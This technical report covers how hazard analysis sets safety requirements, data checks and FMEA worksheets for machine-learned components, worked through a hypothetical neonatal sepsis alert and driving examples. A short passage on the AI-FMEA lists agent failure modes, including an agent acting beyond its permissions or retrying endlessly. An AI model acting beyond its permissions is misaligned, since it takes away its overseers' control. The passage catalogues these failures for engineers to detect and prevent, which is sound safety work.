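For the first factor, they assumed a stationary vehicle at every junction, with a junction every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 (0.0022) ends an approach to a stationary vehicle. They set the third factor to 1, which assumes that every pattern ends in a crash. The product is 2.20 × 10⁻⁷.

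That number looks small because it is a probability per frame. The bound allows one crash per 10,000 approaches, which is one every 5,000 kilometres at one approach every 500 metres. The true rate could be far lower, since several assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but no manufacturer could release a car on this evidence.

The split by condition shows that the next step is to test more crowded scenes. They account for almost 90% of the bound, although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them than in ordinary scenes. Their share is large because the sample has only 67 frames, which requires a wide margin. If more testing brought the figure for crowded scenes down from 11.0% to 6.7%, the bound would fall more than eightfold without any change to the detector.

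#### What the calculation assumes

The most questionable assumption is that misses in successive frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably miss it in every frame. They propose separate calculations for typical and unusual vehicles. In the extreme case, where the detector detects each vehicle in either every frame or none, the chance of the full pattern in ordinary scenes is 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ calculated by assuming independence.

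They also assume that everything else in the car works as designed, and that the test frames represent the roads on which the car will drive, here those of a small German city by day in clear summer weather. The case study covers only missed detections, not misjudged positions or speeds. These limits don't invalidate the structure of the argument, which states each assumption and includes it in the calculation. But one worked pattern is far from a complete argument for a car, and the case study doesn't specify a value for the residual.

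### How AMLAS passes requirements to the model

AMLAS, the University of York guidance that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, applies more widely than ISCaP, which is specific to perception in automated cars. It is meant to help a team build a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the model's safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. The first two stages connect hazards to the model.

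In the first stage, the team uses the safety requirements for the whole system to decide what the component containing the model must do to help meet them. The team states the component's requirements without referring to machine learning or any performance measure. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to consider backup at this point, including people who check the output, and to account for those people's tendency to trust automation too much. For a model that screens X-ray images for cancer, the requirement depends partly on how closely an independent clinician examines each result.

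In the second stage, the team translates the component's requirement into requirements that a model developer can test. These must cover both performance and robustness (still performing well when conditions vary). If the team discovers a new kind of failure while analysing the model's outputs, it returns to the system's hazard analysis.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show the two stages with a car that must obey stop signs. The car's developers first decide how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs on such a journey gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many video frames, so the detector can miss it in some of them. The developers must also allow for the car's speed and its brakes in bad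 weather. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames within 80 metres of it. It must also report non-existent signs in fewer than 1% of frames and place real signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The order of these steps is sensible, but Paterson and colleagues give no intermediate figures, so a reader can't check that the steps lead to 95%. The 1% limit on false signs also depends heavily on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, it would allow a false stop sign every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the car waits until it has detected the sign in several frames before it brakes.

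For the model itself, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates the objects. A combined score can hide a weakness in one of the three, and the 2021 guidance warns against relying too much on any single measure. They therefore require the team to show that a model with this score also meets each of the original requirements. The model must reach the same score in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.

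AMLAS assumes that the system's hazard analysis is correct. If the PHA for the ward had left out H2, a team could follow all six stages correctly and still have no requirement on false alarms.

### Model requirements derived from hazards since 2025

The hard part of tracing a hazard to model errors is the arithmetic that connects them, and AMLAS gives little detailed help with it. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) finds the same gap in a survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025). Pai's paper includes a derivation that a reader can follow from start to finish.

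Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a "no entry" sign. Pilots also watch for these signs, so a faulty alert has only minor severity. Aviation guidance permits a probability of one in 1,000 per flight hour for failures of that severity. This allowance is divided among the parts of the system, so the model and its supporting software may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxiing operations.

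The camera supplies 12 images during each approach, and the software confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them. Seven misses therefore lose the sign. If the model misses the sign in a single image with probability *p*, and the images are independent, the chance of losing it is:

P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This stays within the limit as long as *p* is no more than about 12.4%. Pai sets *p* at 10% to leave a margin, so the model needs a sensitivity of at least 90% per image. At that sensitivity, the chance of losing a sign is about 5 in 100,000 according to the formula. A fairly ordinary model can meet this strict limit because the system gives it 12 chances.

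Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they show the same sign seconds apart. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements, provided that the team checks them on realistic sequences. That check has to include the limit for the whole approach. Suppose a model detects nine out of ten signs in every image of them and misses the tenth in every image. Its sensitivity per image is 90%, as required, but it misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai's requirements include the limit for the whole approach, so a team that tests all of them would discover the problem.

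He also estimates that the team would need 26,393 independent test images, using a bound that holds for any distribution of inputs. He calls this figure pessimistic and expects other statistical methods to need fewer.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, attempt a longer chain for a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on a highway. They start by requiring that the car leave the safe part of the road no more than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive that the car's estimate of its sideways position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for no more than 143 consecutive frames. At the end of the chain, the model must detect more than 91.0% of lane markings, and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real.

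Their requirement for overall accuracy is less convincing because it rests largely on judgement. Errors tend to persist from frame to frame, and a calculation that allows for this gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%. They settle on 88.9%, citing other safeguards in the car and the results of validation. This raises the permitted share of errors from 2.7% to 11.1%, but they do not quantify the safeguards, and they leave the full derivation to later work.

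These examples are worked out on paper, but carmakers also use quantitative safety arguments to get real systems approved. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW combined risk analysis with statistical methods to develop its first Level 3 system and get regulatory approval for it. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted.

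### A sensitivity requirement for the sepsis alert

R1 requires staff to treat every infant with sepsis in time. No alert can guarantee that, so the hospital has to decide how many late treatments it will accept. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such limits on an existing system's performance, on standards or on the views of people who know the setting. Suppose the limit is 8 infants a year. If one late treatment in 20 is fatal, as guessed earlier, that would mean 0.4 deaths a year, or four in ten years.

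The calculation has the same three factors as ISCaP, which here are how many infants develop sepsis, what share of them the alert misses and what share of those the staff also miss:

100 × (1 − sensitivity) × (1 − share noticed by staff) ≤ 8

Solving for sensitivity gives:

sensitivity ≥ 1 − 8 / (100 × (1 − share noticed by staff))

| Share of missed cases that staff notice | Minimum sensitivity |
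|---|---|
| 70% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 0% | 92% |

The 73% and 87% are rounded from 73.3% and 86.7%. The ward's alert has a sensitivity of 80%, so it meets the limit if staff notice at least 60% of the cases it misses. If they noticed only 40%, 12 infants a year would not be treated in time, which exceeds the limit.

The team also has to define what counts as a detection. The model reassesses each infant at intervals, and one missed assessment does little harm if the next one triggers an alert. The model leads to H1 when it gives no alert early enough for staff to examine the infant and start treatment within the time limit. The team should therefore calculate sensitivity per infant, counting only alerts that leave staff enough time, because the share of individual readings classified correctly does not measure whether each infant was detected in time.

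Even with the right definition, a small test may not show that the model meets the requirement. Suppose the model detects 80 of 100 infected infants in a test. With the 99% margin that Salay and colleagues use, its true sensitivity could be as low as 70%, which is below the required 73%. At the same detection rate, the low end of the margin would be above 73% only if the test included about 240 infected infants, and the ward would take nearly two and a half years to see that many.

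A more sensitive alarm setting would help with H1 but cause more false alarms, making H2 more likely. It could also weaken the human backup if nurses tire of false alarms or come to rely on the alert. A hospital that raises the sensitivity from 80% to 87% should therefore measure the staff's share again. The model can also stop meeting the requirement after release if its sensitivity falls.

The annual total can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose 20 of the 100 infected infants are very small. The alert detects 10 of these and 70 of the other 80, so its overall sensitivity is still 80%. Of the infants it misses, staff notice 5 of the 10 very small ones and 9 of the 10 others, which is still 70% overall. Six infants a year are still not treated in time, so the ward stays within its limit. But five of the six are very small, which means one in four very small infants with sepsis is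 not treated in time, compared with one in 80 of the others. The team would need a separate limit for very small infants, and enough of them in the data to test it.

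## Finding the gaps and labelling errors in the data that matter for safety

A separate limit for very small infants is of little use if the hospital can't test it. The test data may contain too few such infants, or the records may give the wrong diagnosis for some of them. Any large data set has more faults than a team can fix, and the hazard list helps the team choose which ones to fix. For example, a wrong hour of onset in an infant's record can lead to H1, whereas nobody needs to correct a misspelt street name because it can't lead to H1 or H2.

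### The data FMEA

The data hazard analysis that Carter and colleagues proposed in the Journal of System Safety is a systematic way to make this choice. They write about army aviation, where a certification authority has to approve software before it flies. They suggest FMEA as one suitable technique. A data FMEA examines the contents of a data set rather than the parts of a machine. For each source, sample, signal and recorded attribute, analysts ask how it could be wrong or missing and how that would affect the model.

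The analysts start from the system's hazard assessment, which gives the severity of each system-level failure. They also need the data requirements and the plan for obtaining the data, including the reasons for collecting each kind. Carter and colleagues place the analysis before the team chooses sources or collects data, so that the attributes that matter most for safety get priority. After collection, the analysts check whether the data set covers every worksheet entry with severe consequences. Separate statistical checks then measure how well the data represent the operating conditions.

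If the data set has a gap, the team can create synthetic data or add a requirement elsewhere in the system. On the ward, for example, nurses could more frequently examine infants whom the data cover poorly. If a gap remains, the team records it in its verification documents and reports it to the certification authority. A hospital could similarly record the gap and report it to whoever approves the alert for use, who might then restrict the alert to infants above a certain weight.

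Carter and colleagues don't work through an analysis of their own. Their sample worksheet comes from a list for computer vision and has columns for the location of a problem, a guide word, the consequences and the risk. They would add the expected effect on the model and, where figures exist, a probability. A version for the sepsis alert could look like this, with a column for the hazard so that each row gets a severity:

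| Data item | What could be wrong | Effect on the model or its test | Hazard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants under 1,000 g | Rarer in the data than on the ward | The model misses more of them, and the overall score hides this | H1, catastrophic | Get records from a hospital that treats them; test them separately |
| Hour of onset | Later than the first signs | The model learns to alert late | H1, catastrophic | Take the hour from the nurses' notes |
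| Diagnosis | "No sepsis" for an infected infant | The model learns to ignore such cases; the test may overstate sensitivity | H1, catastrophic | Have a second doctor review doubtful cases |
| Diagnosis | "Sepsis" because of a contaminated blood sample | The model learns to alert for healthy infants | H2, critical | Ask for a second sample or clinical signs |
| Monitor readings | All from one type of monitor | Errors on other types are unpredictable | H1 and H2 | Collect readings from every type in use |
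| Home address | Misspelt | None | None | None |

Carter and colleagues report no trial of the method, so it is unclear how many faults it would reveal that a careful data scientist would miss.

### Guide words for finding what could be wrong

The second column of the worksheet depends on what the analysts think of. Chemical engineers have addressed the same problem since the 1970s with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team combines the properties of each part of a plant with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". Combining "less" with "flow", for instance, prompts the team to discuss what would happen if too little liquid came through a pipe.

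Computer vision experts have done this for images in a list called CV-HAZOP, which is the source of the sample worksheet. It had 1,469 entries when Carter and colleagues described it in 2023. An entry might combine a light source with "more" and give glare as the consequence. A team can then check whether its data set includes images with glare. Cameras have much the same difficulties in cars, aircraft and robots, so experts can compile such a list once for many projects. But a general list can't include the severity of a hazard in a particular system. Glare that hides a pedestrian from a car's camera may be harmless to a camera that counts parcels. Without knowing the severity, a team has little basis for deciding which entries to deal with first. The ward would also have to write its own list, because its data are not images.

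*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to how a model is made. Its method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the model's life cycle and the inside of the model. The example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. One hazard at the system level is an erratic trajectory. At the two lower levels, a "latent hazard" is something that cannot lead directly to an accident, such as low prediction accuracy caused by labelling mistakes. In this report's terms, a latent hazard is a cause.

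Some of their new guide words suit data well. "Wrong" applies to a label that someone could correct, and "incapable" to data that nobody can label. An infant on the ward, for example, might move to another hospital before doctors reach a diagnosis, so the ward's records wouldn't contain the right label. Leaving such infants out of the data may create a new gap, since the sickest are probably the most likely to move.

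HILLS is weaker at connecting the levels. Wrong labels and impossible labels both lead to the same latent hazard, low prediction accuracy. Qi and colleagues judge whether a latent hazard contributes to a vehicle hazard by looking for matching guide words, such as "no localisation" at the lower level and "no action" at the upper one. They acknowledge that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words at both levels. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking causes to effects, but its numbers are illustrative, and they describe its practical use as an open challenge. One of their remedies for bad labels is to keep the model's accuracy on critical objects above a threshold, "X". A calculation like the one that produced the 73% figure for the sepsis alert could supply a value for X.

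*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, lists 24 properties that data may need, including completeness, timeliness, consistency (of units, for example) and "Goldilocks" (neither too much data nor too little). A team first asks which properties the system relies on and what would happen if the data lost them. It must then link each risk to a particular data item and property. Many of the 24, such as who may see the data, have little to do with H1 or H2, but fidelity (how well the data match the real world) matters a great deal. A record can be complete, uncorrupted and correctly formatted but contain a wrong diagnosis, which no automatic check of the database would reveal.

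Guide words don't guarantee that a team thinks of everything. SCSC mentions a HAZOP from 2020 that used its own guide words. The participants had considered bad data that the system detected and rejected, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. A team can overlook a similar problem in training data. If nurses take sensors off an infant during emergency treatment, a script that discards records with missing readings will discard some of the most severe cases.

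### An average that hides a gap: infants under 1,000 g

The first row of the worksheet concerns the smallest infants. Suppose that 40 of the ward's 100 infected infants weigh less than 1,000 g, and that the alert detects 65% of these and 90% of the rest:

| | Under 1,000 g | 1,000 g or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected infants a year | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 65% | 90% | 80% |
| Detected | 26 | 54 | 80 |
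| Missed | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The overall sensitivity is still 80%, but 14 of the 20 missed infants are in the smaller group. (The 20 very small infants in the previous section could be the lightest of these 40. The alert would then detect 10 of those 20 and 16 of the other 20.)

The hospital's limit was 8 late treatments per 100 infected infants. Applied to each group separately, it allows 3.2 a year among the 40 small infants and 4.8 among the other 60. If staff notice 70% of the missed cases in both groups, the results are:

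Under 1,000 g: 14 × 0.30 = 4.2, which exceeds 3.2

1,000 g or more: 6 × 0.30 = 1.8, which is within 4.8

The total is 6, so the ward as a whole meets its limit, but the smaller infants do not. Staff would have to notice at least 77% of the cases the alert misses among the smaller infants to bring that group within the limit.

The composition of the test data affects the result too. Suppose the hospital that supplied the data sends most of its smallest infants elsewhere, so only 10 of the 100 infected infants in the test weigh less than 1,000 g. The same model then scores:

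(0.10 × 65%) + (0.90 × 90%) = 87.5%

With that figure, the team would predict fewer than four late treatments a year instead of six, even though every test record is correct. It can avoid this error by weighting the two groups by their shares on the ward, provided the test includes enough small infants to estimate sensitivity for them; ten is too few. With 40 small infants, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 50% to 78%, and with 60 larger infants it runs from about 80% to 95%. A year of cases would therefore be enough to show that the groups differ, but not to measure the difference precisely.

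A team could divide the infants in many other ways, such as by sex, monitor or time of day. If it tries enough of them, some group will look bad by chance, so it makes sense to choose the groups before the test, based on what doctors know about which infants show different signs or deteriorate faster.

The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause. The model may do badly on small infants because it was trained on too few of them, in which case more records should help, or because their early signs are too faint for any model to detect from these measurements. The team can get some idea of which cause applies by training the model on half of the small infants' records, then on all of them, and comparing the results. If the extra records make no difference, the ward will probably do better to examine small infants more often than to collect more data about them.

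### Filling gaps with simulated data

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety*, Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026) propose simulating them and using the hazard analysis to decide what to simulate. A team following their five steps lists everything worth protecting, lists how each item could be exposed to harm, writes hazard scenarios, simulates thousands of automatically labelled variations of each scenario, and trains the model on the results.

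Their example is a humanoid robot that helps in a kindergarten. A can that falls off a table could hit a child, so the robot must place objects at least 10 cm from the edge. The team builds a virtual classroom, varies the tables, lighting and weight of the can, and labels each scene as a safe placement or an edge violation. The model learns to find the edge of the table and to override any plan that breaks the rule.

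The order of the steps makes sense because each simulated scene traces back to a scenario, and each scenario to someone who could be hurt. But Odinokov and Yavorskiy only describe the pipeline. They report no data set, trained model or test, so there is no evidence yet that a robot trained this way drops fewer cans.

The labels also depend entirely on the 10 cm rule, for which the paper gives no derivation. A heavy can 12 cm from the edge of a wobbly table counts as safe. The simulator applies the rule without mistakes, so the labels will look perfect, but a model could match all of them and children could still get hurt. Smith and colleagues would class such an output as accurate but hazardous.

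The suggestion that regulators could use the same data sets to test the robot is more worrying. If the virtual classroom contains no folding tables, the robot will be neither trained nor tested on them. A test needs at least some real scenes, or scenes that a separate team designed.

On the ward, simulation would help even less to fill the gap in records of small infants. To simulate the early signs of sepsis in an 800 g infant, the team would have to know what those signs look like, and it doesn't have the records to learn that.

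### How common labelling errors are

The best measurements come from images, because people can recheck an image and see what the first labellers missed. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, the German driving data that Salay and colleagues used for their stopped-car example. Several people searched each of the 7,481 images for anyone not yet marked. Eleven people then answered short questions about each candidate, such as whether it was a real human, and doubtful cases went to more people, for an average of about 48 answers per candidate. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurately placed.

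Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, extended the work to more kinds of object and to three other widely used data sets. One of these, Cityscapes, also consists of street scenes. COCO and Pascal VOC show everyday objects. To measure completeness, experts counted the visible objects in 600 random images from each set, or 500 for Cityscapes, and checked how many had no label:

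| | KITTI | Cityscapes | COCO | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects without a label, original data | 41.5% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, after relabelling | 11.6% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 9.3% |
| Missing labels, all objects* | 57.4% | 8.4% | 44.1% | 11.6% |
| Missing labels, clear objects at least 40 pixels high* | 2.4% | 3.6% | 7.3% | 2.4% |

\* Relative to the number of original labels.

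KITTI's figures in the first three rows look very poor, partly because its creators deliberately left some areas unlabelled and marked them "don't care". Most of the missing objects are also small. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on reduces the missing labels from 57.4% to 2.4%. Misplaced boxes are then more common, at 5.5%.

The relevant percentage depends on the hazard. A car that brakes for a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead has to detect a large object, so the low figure is closer to the relevant one. A car on a fast road has to detect people while they are far away and only a few pixels high, and labels for such people are often missing. A team that knows its hazards can recheck the labels of those objects first, rather than all 39,597 in KITTI.

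Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors' scores depended strongly on label quality, although the ranking of the detectors stayed much the same. A stable ranking helps someone choose the best of several models, but a safety analysis needs the actual error rate to compare with a limit. It is less clear how much labelling errors affect the behaviour of a whole car. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) describes the effect on system performance as "insufficiently understood".

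### Ten infected infants recorded as healthy

The direction of a labelling error matters as much as the number of errors. Suppose the test data include the ward's 100 infected infants, but the records list 10 of them as healthy, perhaps because their blood tests failed to detect the infection. Suppose also that the model missed all 10. The team sees 90 infected infants, of whom the model detected 80:

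Measured sensitivity: 80 / 90 = 89%

Predicted number not treated in time: 90 × (10 / 90) × 0.30 = 3

The true figures are 80% and 6. Ten wrong labels have halved the predicted number of late treatments.

They also make the human backup seem less important than it is. With 10 apparent misses a year, staff would need to notice only 20% of them to keep the ward within its limit of 8 late treatments, but with the 20 real misses they have to notice 60%. A hospital that relied on the test and let staff detection fall to 20% would have 16 late treatments a year, twice its limit.

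If the same number of errors affected detected and missed infants in proportion, measured sensitivity would stay at 80%. Of the 10 infected infants recorded as healthy, the model would have detected 8 and missed 2, leaving 72 detected out of 90. The 8 correct alerts would count as false alarms. Labelling errors inflate measured sensitivity when they mainly affect infants the model misses, which is quite likely here because a mild infection can produce both faint signs and a negative blood test.

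A common way to find wrong labels is to look for cases where a model's predictions differ from them. Penquitt and colleagues tested three such methods on the KITTI pedestrian labels. When people checked the suggestions, the methods recovered hundreds of errors with little effort, but even the best missed up to 66% of the errors. On the ward, this approach would find none of the 10 infants. The record lists each of them as healthy and the model gave no alert, so the labels and predictions match.

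The team therefore needs evidence that comes from neither the model nor the blood test. It could start with infants who were recorded as healthy but given a full course of antibiotics, which suggests that their doctors did not believe the test. (In the ward's statistics, these infants would wrongly count towards H2.) It could also look at infants who became seriously ill a day or two later. A random sample of all infants recorded as healthy would be more representative but would have to be large, because few of them are mislabelled.

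The doctors who review these records should not see the original diagnosis first. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a suggested answer, some tended to accept it. The effect was clear for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent for KITTI. It therefore seems to depend on how ambiguous the case is, and early sepsis is often ambiguous.

### Deciding how much checking is enough

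Having two doctors review every record would be expensive. SCSC uses data safety assurance levels, from 0 to 4, to set how rigorously a team must show that its data are fit for use. The 2026 edition of its guidance requires teams to assign and justify these levels, and the 2025 edition explains a default method.

The level depends on the severity of the harm, which comes from the hazard, and on a likelihood rated high, medium or low. H1 can kill one infant at a time, which SCSC rates as "major" because it reserves "catastrophic" for several deaths. The military standard used in the PHA calls a single death catastrophic, so a team that uses both scales has to be careful with the word. A major risk gets level 4 if the likelihood is high, 3 if it is medium and 2 if it is low.

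Teams judge likelihood from five characteristics: how directly an error leads to harm, how much the system depends on the data, and how easily people can prevent, detect and correct errors. For the diagnoses, dependence is high because the model learns the right answers only from them. The other four are arguably medium. The overall likelihood is the lowest of the five ratings, which is medium here, so the diagnoses get level 3. At that level, SCSC highly recommends recording where the test data came from and why the team trusts the source, while at level 2 it only recommends this.

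Taking the lowest rating is lenient, because one favourable answer overrides four bad ones. SCSC acknowledges that this may seem counterintuitive, and allows teams to count a safeguard only if it is in place. Even so, a hospital could rate the likelihood low on the grounds that many people check each diagnosis, and so drop to level 2. If those people all rely on the same blood test, they will all miss the same 10 infants.

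## Failure mode and effects analysis of the model's development

A data FMEA covers the contents of a data set. Many of the faults found this way come from the team's own work, such as a script that drops incomplete records. A process FMEA covers that work step by step. Manufacturers mostly use process FMEA on production lines, where every station adds something to the product and can also spoil it. When the product is a learned model, the stations are stages such as collecting data and training.

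*The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, a 2025 online talk by the engineers behind the ML FMEA, explains why they expect a good process to produce a good model. Torc, the self-driving vehicle company where most of the speakers work, hosted the talk. A good process helps, but it can't make a model detect infections whose early signs are too faint to measure.

### The worksheet, column by column

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual order of work, which starts with the function of each part or step and ends with the ratings and proposed actions. The three entries below are for the sepsis alert, with each worksheet column shown as a line. The ratings are invented.

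| Worksheet column | Cleaning script | Diagnosis labels | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step** | Preprocess data | Label data | Deploy model |
| **Failure mode** | The cleaned data lack some of the most severe cases | Some healthy infants carry the label "sepsis" | The alert runs with the wrong alarm threshold |
| **Cause** | The script discards records with missing readings, and nurses remove sensors in emergencies | Contaminated blood samples | An engineer copies the settings of an earlier version |
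| **Effect on the model** | It misses some severe cases | It gives more false alarms | Its sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% |
| **Effect on the ward** | H1 | H2 | H1 |
| **Severity** | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| **Occurrence** | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Current control** | An engineer reads a sample of the cleaned records | A second doctor reviews doubtful diagnoses | A colleague checks the settings |
| **Detection** | 8 | 3 | 5 |
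| **RPN** | 360 | 84 | 90 |
| **Action** | Make the script report how many infected infants it discards | Accept the label only if a second sample or clinical signs support it | Run recorded cases through the installed alert and compare the results |
| **Owner** | Data engineer | Ward doctor | Software engineer |
| **RPN after the action** | 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 | 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |

Whether something is a failure mode or a cause depends on the step being analysed. A wrong diagnosis is a failure mode of labelling but a cause in the analysis of training. Teams that don't settle this distinction early tend to list the same fault several times under different names.

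*Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024) formally defines severity as a rating of the effect, occurrence as a rating of the cause, and detection as a rating of the control. A failure mode with two causes therefore needs two rows, because one cause may be common and the other rare. Most teams rate from 1 to 10 and some from 1 to 5. A higher number is always worse, so a detection rating of 10 means the control will almost never find the problem. The cleaning script gets a detection rating of 8 because nobody can spot a missing record by reading the records that remain.

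The severity ratings come from the PHA, but its four categories don't convert automatically to a ten-point scale. The hospital rates H1 as 9 and H2 as 7, and reserves 10 for a failure that could kill several infants at once.

Occurrence is hard to rate for a model. On a production line, it is a rate, such as faulty parts per thousand. But a team may collect its training data only once, so the occurrence rating has to mean something like the chance that the cause is present in this project.

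The detection rating should cover only controls that could find the fault before release. A team shouldn't lower it just because staff notice 70% of the cases the alert misses. Noticing that an infant is sick doesn't reveal a faulty script, and the PHA's estimate of six late treatments a year already includes the staff's help.

All three actions lower the occurrence or detection rating but not the severity rating. This is typical of a process FMEA, because improving the process makes a fault rarer or easier to find but doesn't change what happens to an untreated infant. To lower the severity, the hospital would have to change something outside the model's development.

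### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Schmitt and colleagues supply a worksheet with much of this already filled in. It lists failure modes, causes and known good practice for each of the eleven steps. The table gives one example from each.

| Step | What can go wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The requests omit data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly |
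| 2. Collect data | Collection takes so long that the season changes | Set limits on place, season and time of day |
| 3. Ingest data | Readings from different sensors are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise them |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records get through | Check every record against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | The team handles missing values badly | Follow a standard cleaning procedure |
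| 6. Train model | The model fits the training examples too closely | Train and test on different subsets in turn |
| 7. Tune model | The chosen settings don't work on new data | Keep a separate set of data for checking them |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single score | Use several measures and study the errors |
| 9. Deploy model | The team can't undo a bad release | Keep the previous version ready to restore |
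| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Nobody notices that performance has drifted | Compare predictions with outcomes |

Validation comes after deployment, which Paul Schmitt describes in the Torc talk as moving the model from the cloud to the vehicle's own computer. That computer has much less memory and processing power, so the team has to adapt the model to fit, then check the adapted model before using it on the road. A hospital that installs an alert on its own equipment has a similar reason to test it again.

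Guide words help the team find failures that the template doesn't include. In the published example for preprocessing, "missing" leads to badly handled missing values, "incorrect" to wrong scaling of the data, and "too little" to poor choice of features, which are the quantities a model receives as input. The controls match these causes only loosely. The template's suggested control for wrong scaling is to automate the creation of features, and its suggested control for poor features is to document every transformation. Documentation would help someone find the mistake later, but it wouldn't supply the missing feature. Teams should probably treat the controls as prompts and check that each one would stop its cause.

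Analyzing the model's development step by step mainly helps identify causes more precisely. A speaker at the Torc event says that analyses of automated driving often end with the advice to improve the training data. But if the data are the right ones and people annotated them with a systematic error, collecting more would not help.

The 2025 version had no separate step for labelling. *The ML FMEA in Action*, the 2026 revision by Schmitt and colleagues, adds one for constructing ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the answers that the team treats as correct, and a reward signal takes its place in reinforcement learning. For the sepsis alert, this step covers the error of recording ten infected infants as healthy. Besides the hazard analysis in Step Zero, the revision introduces machine learning criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, because the traditional ones proved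 ambiguous when teams applied them to model development.

### When the effect is "poor model performance"

The template leaves the columns for severity and the potential effect on the "higher level system or customer" empty, and the team fills in both from the PHA. In the Torc talk, Schmitt says that severity numbers "cascade down" from the analysis of the whole system. Another speaker, a professional safety assessor, says that using the ML FMEA without a hazard and risk analysis "would be problematic". He adds that how rigorous the work has to be also depends on the hazard, and that the FMEA doesn't determine it.

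Many of the effects in the published material describe only what happens to the model, so it is easy to leave out the hazard. One listed cause, "Inadequate feature engineering can lead to suboptimal model performance", puts a cause and an effect in the same cell. A team that reads this may think it has already dealt with the effect.

Suppose the hospital's team writes "poor model performance" for all three entries and gives each a severity of 6. Severity then no longer affects the order, which depends only on occurrence and detection. The diagnosis labels get 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 and the wrong threshold gets 6 × 2 × 5 = 60, so the labels now come first. With the right severities, the threshold came first, at 90 against 84. And the threshold is a serious matter. At a sensitivity of 60%, the ward would have

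100 × (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.70) = 12

late treatments a year, well above its limit of 8.

The team can make a worse mistake if it judges the effect by the test score. When the supplying hospital sent most of its smallest infants elsewhere, their absence from the data raised the measured sensitivity from 80% to 87.5%, so a team relying on that score would conclude that the missing data had improved the model. The phrase also covers both missed infections and false alarms, which require opposite changes to the alarm threshold.

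### The AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues start from the system in use rather than its development. Their AI-FMEA, published in September 2026, has twelve failure modes at four levels. The first and lowest level is a technical component, such as a model that drifts or is overconfident. The second is the working loop of an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions), where the agent may pick the wrong tool or keep retrying. The third is the agent's conduct, such as acting beyond its permissions, and the fourth is the network of several agents and how people govern it.

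For every failure mode, Pan and colleagues list typical causes, observable signs, and controls. The signs of drift include errors on a fixed set of known cases and accuracy that falls although the inputs look stable. Listing such signs is a useful addition because the ML FMEA mostly names a good practice, such as monitoring, without specifying what to look for.

Much of the AI-FMEA concerns agents and does not apply to the ward, where the model only raises an alert. Its table has no ratings or column for effects. A hospital could still use the table to extend the worksheet beyond release, but would again have to take the hazards and their severity from the PHA.

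### What happened when hospitals did it

Radiotherapy departments have published many FMEAs, often with full ratings. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that plans radiation treatment from a CT scan and a doctor's order. The version studied found the bones by matching each scan to reference anatomies, so it was more automated than learned, but the analysis would be much the same for a learned model.

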